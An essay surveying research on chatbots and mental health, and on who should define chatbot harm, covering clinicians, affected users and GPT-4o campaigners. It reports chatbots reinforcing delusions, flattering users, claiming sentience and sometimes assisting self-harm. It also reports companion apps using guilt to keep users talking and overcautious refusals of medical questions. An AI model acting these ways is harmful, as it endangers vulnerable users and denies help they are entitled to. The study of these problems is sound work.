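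Chatbots have often made this mistake. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent research lab, published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models from eight developers. It simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and graded the models on 14 behaviours it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. GPT-4o and some other older models reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in 2% to 36%. The companies changed many things between those models, so we can't credit clinicians with all of the improvement. But "reinforcing a delusion" is a clinical idea that somebody had to define before anyone could train a model to avoid it or test for it.

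*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help.

Clinical definitions also make comparison possible. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that the lack of a shared taxonomy of mental health crises has held back safety research, and propose one with six categories. Transluce could compare companies only because it applied the same 14 definitions to all of them. If every user had a personal definition of harm, a company could answer any bad result by saying its own users meant something else. Officials who wanted to compare services had the same difficulty with personal recovery.

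Speed also matters. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October, seven weeks after the August version. The first paper on one patient-led measure spent five years in peer review. If the company had waited that long for an agreed definition, millions of people would have been left with the older model and its known faults. Nor can a company read the conversations and decide each case individually. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who could not keep up with the disturbing messages. At this scale, software has to apply written rules, and clinicians have long experience of writing such rules.

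These are good reasons for clinicians to lead on suicide, psychosis and mania. Speed is the weakest of them, because a quick definition helps only if the company acts on it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom it had encouraged to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but the delusion still lasted nearly a month.

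The case for letting clinicians decide is weaker for emotional reliance than for suicide risk. Few people would want a suicidal man left alone because he asked to be, but many would think a lonely man entitled to prefer a chatbot's company to none. Whether his attachment is worth its drawbacks depends partly on what he values, which clinicians have no special training to decide. They can still recognise warning signs, such as a user who wants to stop and can't, but OpenAI's figures give little idea of how well they would do it. The 71% to 77% agreement rate is for clinicians' judgements of ChatGPT's replies. The company published no figure for how often they agreed that a user was emotionally reliant.

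## People who report harm as sources, organisers and authors

OpenAI started with its own definition of harm, but other researchers have started with people who say a chatbot harmed them. Some of those people have also organised, and a few patients have helped write the research.

### Sources

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) set out to build a taxonomy, or list of categories, of harm from first-hand accounts. Seven of the eleven authors worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, and three others had been interns there. The team surveyed 283 adults in the summer of 2024. Participants had to live in the United States, have lived experience of mental health problems and say that a chatbot had affected them badly. Nearly all came through UserTesting, a website that pays people to comment on products, and received about $10 each.

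This is a quick way to find people, but it favours some kinds of harm over others. Three-quarters of the participants were 35 or younger. To take part, people had to have noticed the harm, blamed the chatbot for it and felt well enough to fill in a long form. The survey would have missed a man who still believed that ChatGPT had chosen him to save the world, because he would not have thought he had been harmed.

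Participants first described an incident in their own words. They then picked from lists of 15 things the chatbot might have done and 12 ways it might have affected them, or added their own. They did none of the sorting that followed. Two of the researchers put about a quarter of the answers into provisional categories, four refined these, and all the authors agreed on a version to show to a group of advisers. The finished taxonomy has 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts, such as the user's income, past traumas or surroundings.

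Several of the final categories were not on the ready-made lists, so they probably came from what people wrote.

| Category | On the ready-made lists? | What one participant described |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Asking for advice on anxiety and being told only to see a doctor |
| Loss of individuality | Yes | Asking for help with alcohol and getting the number of a suicide hotline |
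| Erasure | No | Asking how people had treated enslaved Black women and getting a warning about abuse of the platform |
| Emotional insensitivity | No | Asking how to get a roommate to move out and getting blunt advice, with no questions about the situation |
| Feeling unsupported | No | Turning to a robot for help and finding that even the robot couldn't help |
| Triggering past negative experiences | No | Reading examples that closely resembled painful events in the participant's own life |

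OpenAI's categories of severe symptoms, suicide and emotional reliance differ from the impacts that Chandra and colleagues list. The two lists overlap on attachment, since Chandra and colleagues include emotional attachment, social withdrawal and choosing AI over people. But OpenAI worries about a chatbot becoming too important to someone, while many participants complained of one that was cold, gave stock answers or turned them away. Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* quotes OpenAI as saying that it trains ChatGPT to "guide people toward real-world support". One survey participant described a chatbot that seemed to suggest professional therapy, which the participant could not afford. A company that checked only whether its chatbot made a referral would count that reply as a success.

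People with lived experience disagreed about whether chatbots should refuse medical questions. One survey participant found it frustrating that a chatbot wouldn't answer "a simple question about my meds". One of the advisers wanted filters that would stop chatbots from giving any medical advice.

The taxonomy also sets no minimum severity for harm. About half of the incidents interfered with daily activities, but 43% had a barely noticeable effect on daily life and 5% had no noticeable effect. Severity was hard to predict from what the chatbot did. When one participant asked for help with a CV, the chatbot left out key information, and the participant became depressed and had suicidal thoughts for days. The 15 contexts help explain why the same reply can annoy one person and endanger another, but most are facts about a user's life that a company's software can't detect unless the user mentions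 them.

The seven advisers had more influence than the people surveyed. They belonged to a standing advisory board on technology and mental health, and the researchers chose them partly because they already spoke for large groups of people with mental health problems. In three one-hour workshops, they commented on the taxonomy, chose the combinations of behaviour and impact that most needed attention, and proposed remedies. The researchers revised the taxonomy after the first workshop. The researchers thank six board members by name for helping to shape it, but none of them is an author.

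On the scale of participation set out earlier, the survey participants supplied data, and the researchers consulted the board members. The researchers also asked the survey participants what developers, users and regulators ought to do, which Arnstein would have counted as weak consultation. Neither the participants nor the board members could stop the researchers from adopting a category, and nothing in the paper obliges Microsoft to use the taxonomy.

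Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, interviewed 17 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. Participants tried a chatbot called Zenny in up to four situations taken from earlier studies, such as looking for a new therapist. They wanted advice that fitted their own lives but were reluctant to give a chatbot the personal details it would need. They too supplied data, but Dong Whi Yoo, who coded the interviews, has lived experience of chronic mental health conditions and volunteers for NAMI. He and the participants shared experience of mental illness, which is different from having been harmed by a chatbot.

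### Organisers

The Human Line Project, whose web form supplied the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, grew out of a chat among a few people on Reddit in 2025. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how one founder, the Canadian business coach Etienne Brisson, looked for help after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was hospitalised involuntarily for three weeks. Brisson found little, so he wrote to about 25 people who had posted similar stories. About ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospitalisations.

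Another founder was Allan Brooks. Adler later analysed his conversations with ChatGPT. When Brooks told his story to the New York Times, a man in upstate New York whom NPR calls James was still trying to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI, and had spent $900 on a computer to do it. A few paragraphs into the article, James realised that the same thing had happened to him. He joined the group and now moderates it with Brooks. It has about 200 members, who talk in text channels and on weekly calls.

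Former psychiatric patients also built their movement by comparing stories, but the stories gave them reason to trust their own judgement. James learned that his supposed discovery was a delusion. The Human Line Project therefore agrees with clinicians that the unusual belief is itself the problem, which many psychiatric survivors dispute. It tries to talk people out of their beliefs about a chatbot, while the Hearing Voices Movement helps people live with their voices.

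Members call what happened to them a "spiral" and people who have been through one "spiralers". A person can say she was in a spiral without accepting a diagnosis, and the word describes something that happened between her and a product, not a defect in her. Researchers at Stanford have since used "delusional spirals" in the title of a paper. A New York Times headline in June 2025 had already used "spiraling" to describe chatbots' effect on people, so the group is not the only source of the word.

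The group's idea of getting better also draws little on psychiatry. Brooks told NPR that if this were a disease, the cure would be "human connection". Members share photographs of their pets, make art together once a week and remind one another to go outside. James values the calls because people disagree with him and take time to answer, which ChatGPT never did. The moderators say the group does not replace therapy, and Brooks has a therapist.

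At first almost anyone could join. According to Harrison Dupré, several people still in crisis got in and posted long messages, often written by a chatbot, arguing that their discoveries were real. Moderators now meet applicants on a video call before admitting them. The moderators have most success with people who have already begun to doubt. Brooks says he gets as many emails from people who insist he was never delusional and was on to something as from people who want help.

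Those correspondents are affected users too, but the group can't represent their opinion, because it exists partly to change that opinion. This matters little when somebody can check the belief. Brooks stopped believing in his mathematics after a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, told him that what ChatGPT had claimed was impossible. Religious and spiritual beliefs are harder to check. Brooks asked Harrison Dupré, "How can you tell someone that they're wrong?" Users who feel attached to a chatbot and report no harm are also mostly outside the group, because they have no reason to join.

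American ex-patients and patients' relatives had built rival organisations, but here chatbot users and their relatives share one. Brisson joined as a relative. So did a moderator known as Dex, who is divorcing his wife after she came to believe that she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He told NPR that the hardest situation is when somebody has recently left a spiral and still speaks of their chatbot with reverence. The moderators have given families a separate channel, so that a woman whose son has disappeared doesn't have to read how wonderful a spiral felt. Yet Dex also finds these accounts useful. People describe feeling important and closely listened to, which made him wonder whether he had failed to give his wife that. James says that hearing from families shows him where he was heading.

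Still, a relative can describe only part of what happened. Neither NPR nor Harrison Dupré quotes Dex's wife, who might not agree that she was in a spiral or that it ended her marriage. Some of the harm the group describes to reporters or officials is to people who have not said they were harmed.

By late 2025 the group had collected nearly 250 claims of harm and had spoken to lawmakers in the United States and Canada. It had helped 357 people by March 2026, according to *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds* (Patriquin, 2026). In November 2025 Brooks was one of several people who sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was a reckless product that had damaged his mind, his livelihood and his relationships. A lawsuit gives an affected user the unusual power to decide what to call the harm and whom to blame for it, and to make the company answer him. But a judge or jury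 decides whether he is right, using legal categories that he did not write.

Members of the Human Line Project control their own definition of a spiral, which puts them at the top of the participation scale within their organisation, but no company, clinic or insurer has to accept that definition. They can influence other definitions only by persuasion, and the group's most useful asset has been its access to people willing to share their conversations.

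### What the Stanford researchers counted

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people. Most of the work took place at Stanford University. Brisson told Patriquin that his group had referred 12 of the 19. Others answered a public appeal. On its recruitment page, SPIRALS, the team asks "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" and invites people to describe it and, if they wish, send transcripts.

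At that stage, people judged for themselves whether they had been harmed. The researchers then left out logs that were not in English, were difficult to process, or did not appear to show delusions. They do not report how many they left out for the last reason. Suppose a chatbot had flattered a woman for two years, kept her up at night and drawn her away from her friends. If she had always known it was a program and had believed nothing strange, the researchers would have left out the log she sent in.

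The exclusion is defensible in a study of delusions. But because the researchers selected all 19 logs for signs of delusion, the study can't be used to estimate what share of the people who report harm from chatbots were ever deluded. A reader who took it as an account of chatbot harm in general would miss everyone like the woman with no strange beliefs.

The researchers also wrote the 28 codes they used to describe the messages. Five of the researchers read samples of the logs and proposed themes, and a psychiatrist on the team guided the revisions. They drew ideas from the DSM and the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, the same scale psychiatrists had used to define remission in 2005. They began with 53 codes and narrowed them down over several rounds. A language model then applied the codes to every message.

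The study found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and chatbots presenting themselves as sentient in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. These figures are rough, because in a test on 560 messages, human raters agreed with only about six in ten of the labels the model had applied. Two researchers read every message the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

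One of the codes shows how much their definitions depend on who writes them. Moore and colleagues count a "reflective summary", in which the chatbot restates what the user has just said, as a form of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). They found it in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. Chandra and colleagues' advisers, who had lived experience of mental health problems, recommended that chatbots use reflective listening to help someone until professional help is available. Both could be right, since restating a man's grief may comfort him, but restating his theory of faster-than-light travel may convince him that it makes sense. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes also fit harmless conversations, but anyone who used this code to score a chatbot would penalise it for responding in a way that some patients want.

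The researchers propose that general-purpose chatbots should not express romantic or platonic interest in users or misrepresent themselves as sentient. This rule would affect people well beyond the 19 participants, including those who bond with a chatbot and come to no harm. All 19 participants had felt some bond with the chatbot, and the researchers believe from reading the logs that these bonds helped to drive the delusions. They had no comparison group of unharmed people with similar bonds, so they can't say how often such a bond leads to a delusion.

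The participants' role was to supply data, although some gave up a great deal of privacy to do it. Moore and colleagues thank Brisson, Brooks and the Human Line Project for finding participants but do not list them as authors. Morrin and colleagues' study also depended on the Human Line Project, but the group's chief executive was a co-author of that paper.

Researchers could not have consulted everyone in the sample. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot, and relatives supplied some of the logs. A rule that lets only affected users define harm would leave out the worst cases.

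Interviews give living participants more room to explain themselves. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* describes a related study of nine people who had been through spirals. More than half had first turned to chatbots for work and practical tasks, so a company that looked for danger only among lonely people seeking companionship would have overlooked them.

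Moore and colleagues hope that a vocabulary for psychological harm will help more people come forward, though the former patients of the 1970s worked out their own vocabulary.

### Authors

A patient co-wrote one of the best-known attempts to clarify what "AI psychosis" means. Spencer Roux, a member of a patient advisory board at Harvard, published a viewpoint in The Lancet with Matthew Flathers, a computer scientist, and John Torous, a psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis. It presents the typology mentioned earlier, which describes four roles a chatbot can have in a delusion. Torous gave the Harvard Gazette an example of each.

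| Role | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness | A person who was unlikely to become ill starts using a chatbot and develops symptoms |
| Amplifier | Makes an existing illness worse | A patient who was managing well stays up all night with a chatbot romance, sleeps less and withdraws from people |
| Co-author | Develops a story with the user that encourages risky action | A British teenager told a chatbot that he was an assassin, and it supported his plan to kill the queen |
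| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | A person who is developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers |

Distinguishing the roles is useful because they call for different responses. Taking the chatbot away might help the patient who is up all night, but it probably would not stop the schizophrenia of the person in the last example, who would likely find another object. Roles can also overlap. James believed ChatGPT was alive, which made it the object of his delusion, and it may also have helped him develop the story.

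An affected user can't easily determine which role applies to her, because the first two depend on medical history. Brooks says he had no mental health problems before his spiral, so by his own account ChatGPT was a catalyst. Torous cautions that press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia. He adds that people in these stories have often been sleeping badly and seeing nobody, which can trigger psychosis in someone with a genetic predisposition. He thinks true catalyst cases are very rare. An AI company's lawyer could quote him in its defence, because worsening an illness sounds less serious than causing one.

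Later evidence has not settled the matter. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre were in people having their first episode of psychosis. This fits the catalyst role, but everyone who develops schizophrenia has a first episode, whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of these patients might have become ill in the same month anyway.

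It is unclear how much Roux shaped the four roles. The Harvard Gazette credits Roux with bringing in the patient's perspective, but Torous does not say in the interview who devised which parts. Roux's comment was about treatment: "You have to have hope that people in treatment can get better." Hope was also central to the recovery movement, though Deegan and Anthony did not make it depend on treatment. The typology is a clinician's tool that sorts cases by history and symptoms and leaves out what the experience meant to the person.

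Even so, co-authorship counts as sharing decisions, at least formally, because medical journals expect every author to approve the final text. Roux could have refused to sign, an option none of Chandra and colleagues' advisers had. That power covered only one article, and no hospital or company has to adopt its categories. The Harvard Gazette also presents Roux as a patient adviser, not as someone harmed by a chatbot. A person can know a great deal about psychosis without knowing much about delusions that develop while using a chatbot.

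A different approach would start with what the experience meant. In July 2026 Sascha DuBrul, who has lived experience of psychosis and what he calls extreme states, was due to speak about his encounters with AI at an event on "AI psychosis". The announcement, ISPS-US's *Minds at the Margin* (2026), describes him as arguing for "self-authorship" and knowledge that communities build together over "diagnostic efficiency". This position is much closer to the survivor movement than anything in the four roles. DuBrul controlled the content of his talk, but giving a talk does not give anyone a say in how clinicians or companies classify cases.

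### An agenda set at Chapel Hill

In October 2026 a new body, the AI Psychological Research Coalition, held its first conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. According to the coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026), the meeting was meant to give researchers and policymakers a common programme. The guest list is important because whoever sets such a programme influences which harms will have definitions and measures in a few years.

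The coalition describes attendees as "psychologists and civil society leaders". Chatterjee's NPR report, *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (2026), mentions psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) adds that organisers put academics into working groups with campaigners, policy specialists, journalists and funders, and had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities.

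Affected users are not on any of these lists. Some may have attended anyway, since a campaigner or psychologist can also have had a bad experience with a chatbot, but that is different from being invited because of that experience. SAMHSA invited consumers as consumers to its 2004 meeting on recovery. Unless the coalition did something similar, its conference doesn't reach even the level of consultation for affected users, whatever it achieved for parents.

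Parents have good reason to be there, especially those whose children have died. But they may know less than they think about why children use chatbots. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped convene the conference, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state and found that two to four children in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. He told NPR that pupils were using chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers".

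## Users who dispute that their attachment is a harm

Many adult users have publicly explained why they use chatbots, unlike Prinstein's pupils, who kept their reasons from the adults around them. Some of these users deny that their attachment is harming them. They say the bond helps and that the harm came when a company took the chatbot away or when other people called them ill for missing it. They made this case most forcefully after the companion app Replika changed in 2023 and after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, briefly in 2025 and permanently in 2026.

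### Replika in 2023

Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and subscribers could exchange sexual messages with it, which was called erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka, Replika's developer, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. One man's companion had flirted with him the day before, but now replied "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. People wanted their old companions back, and some wanted refunds. Seven weeks later, Luka let anyone who had joined before February switch back.

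*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums in January and February 2023. Software labelled each post as positive, negative or neutral. After the app update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, but had fallen by one point in the same weeks of 2022, so the update almost certainly caused the change. Sad posts averaged 43 a day and angry ones 30, but that gap could be due to chance, so the counts don't show whether people were mainly mourning a partner or complaining about a product.

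Some users believed that their companion no longer existed. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) summarises research on the episode in which users still had the app and their account but concluded from how the companion now behaved that it was somebody else.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In September, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

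OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners replied that free users could not choose it at all and that the system kept moving everyone else to GPT-5. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were rebelling partly because the newer model seemed colder.

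The campaign continued after the retirement, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). About thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. By October 2026, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. Another, asking OpenAI to release the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for non-commercial research, had only 472. The campaigners' demands shrank. They first asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, later asked it to stop substituting other models and to publish the weights, and finally asked it at least not to delete them. Their only clear victory was the restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025.

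*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), one of two studies of what the campaigners wrote, examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. Two researchers coded all the posts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had named his companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Only 31 posts used strong language to describe the change as forced on users, but 52% of them talked about rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice.

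*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and included 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Of these posts, 27,560 contained at least one specific demand, and many contained several.

| What campaigners demanded | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain its decisions, respond to users and take responsibility | 46% |
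| Access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to interference with how the model behaved | 21% |
| More control over which model they used | 20% |
| An end to portrayals of users as addicted, delusional or fake | 13% |
| Respect for the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
| A fairer transition to new models | 12% |
| Preservation of the model, or a way to run it independently | 4% |
| Compensation or another remedy | 1% |

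These percentages are rough. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu has checked its sorting of people's reasons against a human's, but not yet its sorting of their demands. Accounts also averaged about ten posts each, so a committed minority may have written much of the total. Still, campaigners asked for an explanation slightly more often than for the model, and they almost never asked for money.

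In its announcement, OpenAI treated the campaign as customer feedback. It said that some paying users needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and that their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The users therefore influenced the product, but they may have pushed it in the opposite direction from the clinicians, since GPT-5.1 Instant scored worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance.

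### The users' argument and the reply to it

A hypothetical woman who is often anxious at night talks to GPT-4o, calms down, sleeps and goes to work. One campaigner wrote of the model, "He brings me comfort and calms me down whenever I feel down". The woman could not have pointed to any injury until August 2025, when a company removed the model and she grieved. She would say that her grief shows how much she had lost. People don't usually take a widow's grief as proof that her marriage was unhealthy, and an expert who takes this woman's grief as proof of dependence is using her injury against her. She chose her companion as an adult, and she knows that it is software. A supporter quoted by QbitAI wrote that still waiting for GPT-4o was not stubbornness, delusion or illness.

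Some research supports parts of this argument. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed survey answers from 467 British and American adults who used chatbots socially, and found that people could have deep companionship with a chatbot without believing it had a mind. Such users are not deluded about what they are talking to, though they may still misjudge what is good for them.

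Users have also identified a harm that experts had overlooked. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms into categories derived from the posts. About 8,500 posts concerned grief when a companion was discontinued or its personality changed, with peaks in August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers, most of them at Google, found no direct equivalent in the expert taxonomies they reviewed. A company using one of those taxonomies could record a user's attachment as a risk but have no category for her grief when it ended the service.

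The best reply is that attachment can do harm that the user doesn't notice. The anxious woman can compare a night with the chatbot to a night alone, but not her life to the one she would have had if she had spent those two years making friends. If her sister calls less often each month, the change may be too gradual for her to feel it as a loss.

Companies may also have designed the attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six companion apps answered users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that they would miss something. These tactics kept people talking longer. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. If a product makes people content with it, their contentment is weaker evidence that it is good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's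 warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern.

That reply needs limits, though, because if contentment and protest both count as symptoms, no user could ever show that she is well. Psychiatrists once made a similar mistake when they took a patient's recovery from schizophrenia as a sign that the diagnosis had been wrong. Anyone who claims the harm is hidden should be able to say what it is and how to look for it, for example by asking how often the woman sees her sister.

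Other users report such harms themselves. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one called r/ChatbotAddiction. The largest theme was addiction, dependence and the displacement of relationships, followed by relapse, recovery and support. Because these people went to forums about harm, their posts can't be used to estimate how common dependence is, but they show that some users consider it a problem themselves. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) found that users on Reddit more widely argue about whether a chatbot is supporting someone or making them dependent.

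The pain doesn't always start with a company's decision, either. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues collected, one woman told her AI companion, "It feels like you're no longer as invested in our relationship." Another participant was sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else. The chatbot may have deepened that loneliness or been the only relief from it.

The harm of losing a companion can also be hard to separate from the harm of depending on it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes a user who kept trying to repair a companion after it changed. The user called this an addiction but could not stop. A critic could say that the change exposed an existing dependence. The user might answer that they would not be compulsively trying to repair the companion if it still worked.

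### What companionship does to people over time

The best-known experiment is a trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in 2025. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The assigned formats and conversation types had small, mixed effects. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

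A smaller trial did have such a comparison, randomly assigning 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. This counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. But the participants used an assigned chatbot for only three weeks, which is very different from spending two years confiding in one they had named.

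The evidence over longer periods is only observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those still heavily engaged a year later had slightly lower well-being. Less time with other people in person accounted for most of that link. The effects were very small. Use that was one standard deviation more intensive at the start was associated, through continued use, with later well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

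Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human company. But they measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. A man whose friends had moved away could have become unhappy first and then talked to Character.AI more. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not complete the follow-up survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

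Sahandi and Banks help explain why users and critics can both be partly right. They sorted the 467 users they surveyed into five groups, from people who treated the chatbot as a tool to people with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more people felt cared for and connected when they used the chatbot. Yet the groups differed only slightly in general loneliness. A chatbot may make someone feel close to it without making them less lonely in the rest of their life. The users were surveyed only once, so the study can't show whether either feeling changed.

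Some people appear to be both helped and dependent. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study that identified "satisfied dependents", users who reported less loneliness but scored higher on problematic use. A clinician might give more weight to the problematic use, while the user might say she used the chatbot to feel less lonely. More precise measurement would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what matters.

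Together, these studies don't show that companionship does the average user great harm or great good. Their evidence is weakest on the minority whose attachment is in dispute, those with intense bonds that have lasted for years. Studies of posts have a gap here too, because De Freitas and colleagues' data stop at the end of February 2023, before Luka restored the old companions. Researchers who followed the same people for a year could have seen who recovered, who found a substitute and who was glad to be free of the attachment.

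### What the Hearing Voices Movement adds

The Hearing Voices Movement began in the Netherlands in the late 1980s, after Patsy Hage persuaded her psychiatrist, Marius Romme, to take her voices seriously. The two appeared on television, and hundreds of voice-hearers contacted them, including people who coped well and had never been psychiatric patients. If many people heard voices and lived contentedly, hearing a voice could not by itself be the illness. The movement then asked what a voice meant to the person hearing it, how much it distressed them and how much power it had over them.

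Users of companion chatbots can use the same reasoning. Loving a chatbot is unusual, but that alone doesn't make it harmful. A definition of harm should also require something like suffering, loss of control or damage to the rest of a person's life. OpenAI's criterion partly does this, since it covers attachment at the expense of something else. Psychiatrists who met only distressed voice-hearers overestimated how dangerous voices were, and researchers who recruit people through forums about addiction or delusions could make the same error about chatbots unless they also recruit elsewhere.

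But the movement never claimed that voices were harmless. Many members came to groups because their voices tormented them, and other members helped them gain some control. A user who says that nobody may question her attachment is asking for more than the movement did. The movement's ideas also fit attachment better than they fit delusion or mania, in which a person's contentment may be part of the problem.

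Hearing voices also differs from using GPT-4o because no company makes the voices, charges a monthly fee for them, adjusts them to keep people listening longer or can switch them off. Voice-hearers who wanted to live with their voices mainly needed other people not to suppress the voices, whereas GPT-4o's users needed OpenAI to keep providing a service. The right to say "I am not ill" does not give anyone a right to a particular product, so the comparison supports the campaigners' objection to being called delusional much better than it supports their demand for access. They would need a different argument for access, perhaps that a company which encourages attachment owes people notice and a gradual ending.

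### When a users' campaign suits the seller

Patient groups have had trouble with company money before. A US Senate inquiry found in 2009 that drug companies had given NAMI, the relatives' organisation, about $23 million in three years, roughly three-quarters of its donations. NAMI described mental illness as biological, which helped to sell drugs. Parents had their own reasons for favouring that account, and the money did not make it false. But outsiders could no longer tell how prominent the account would have been without the funding.

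Replika's users and Luka also wanted some of the same things. People paid for erotic role-play, so users who called its removal a trauma were also making the case for a profitable product. These shared interests can complicate research. For one survey, De Freitas and colleagues worked with Replika's chief executive to recruit 120 users through the company's official channels. When asked to imagine losing their companion for ever, these users rated how much they would mourn at 64 out of 100 on average, higher than for a favourite app, car or brand but lower than for a pet (75). The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, and there is no sign that Luka influenced it. But people who had left Replika in anger or relief were unlikely to see the invitation.

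The GPT-4o campaign is harder to suspect of serving OpenAI, because its supporters posted proof that they had cancelled their subscriptions, accused the company of cruelty and asked for the model's weights so that they could run it without the company. A rival that sells warmer AI companions could still quote them to argue against regulation. A chatbot company may also be able to influence a user group without funding it, as a drug company funds a patient group, because the members already talk to its product every day.

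OpenAI could benefit from describing the attachment as unhealthy. Families began to sue the company in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions. Retiring the model removed a legal risk, although OpenAI's announcement mentioned only low use and better replacements. A company that called a bond valuable while selling the product can start calling it unhealthy when it wants to withdraw the product. To find out which description fits, researchers need to hear from contented users, unhappy users and people who have left, in a sample that neither the company nor the campaign has chosen.

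## Advance statements: users setting their own limits

A person in a delusional episode may not realise that anything is wrong. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a British man in his thirties who had slept about five hours in six nights after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He thought he had a perfected brain that scientists should study. When he asked ChatGPT what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". This reasoning would rule out mania in anyone who asks whether he is manic.

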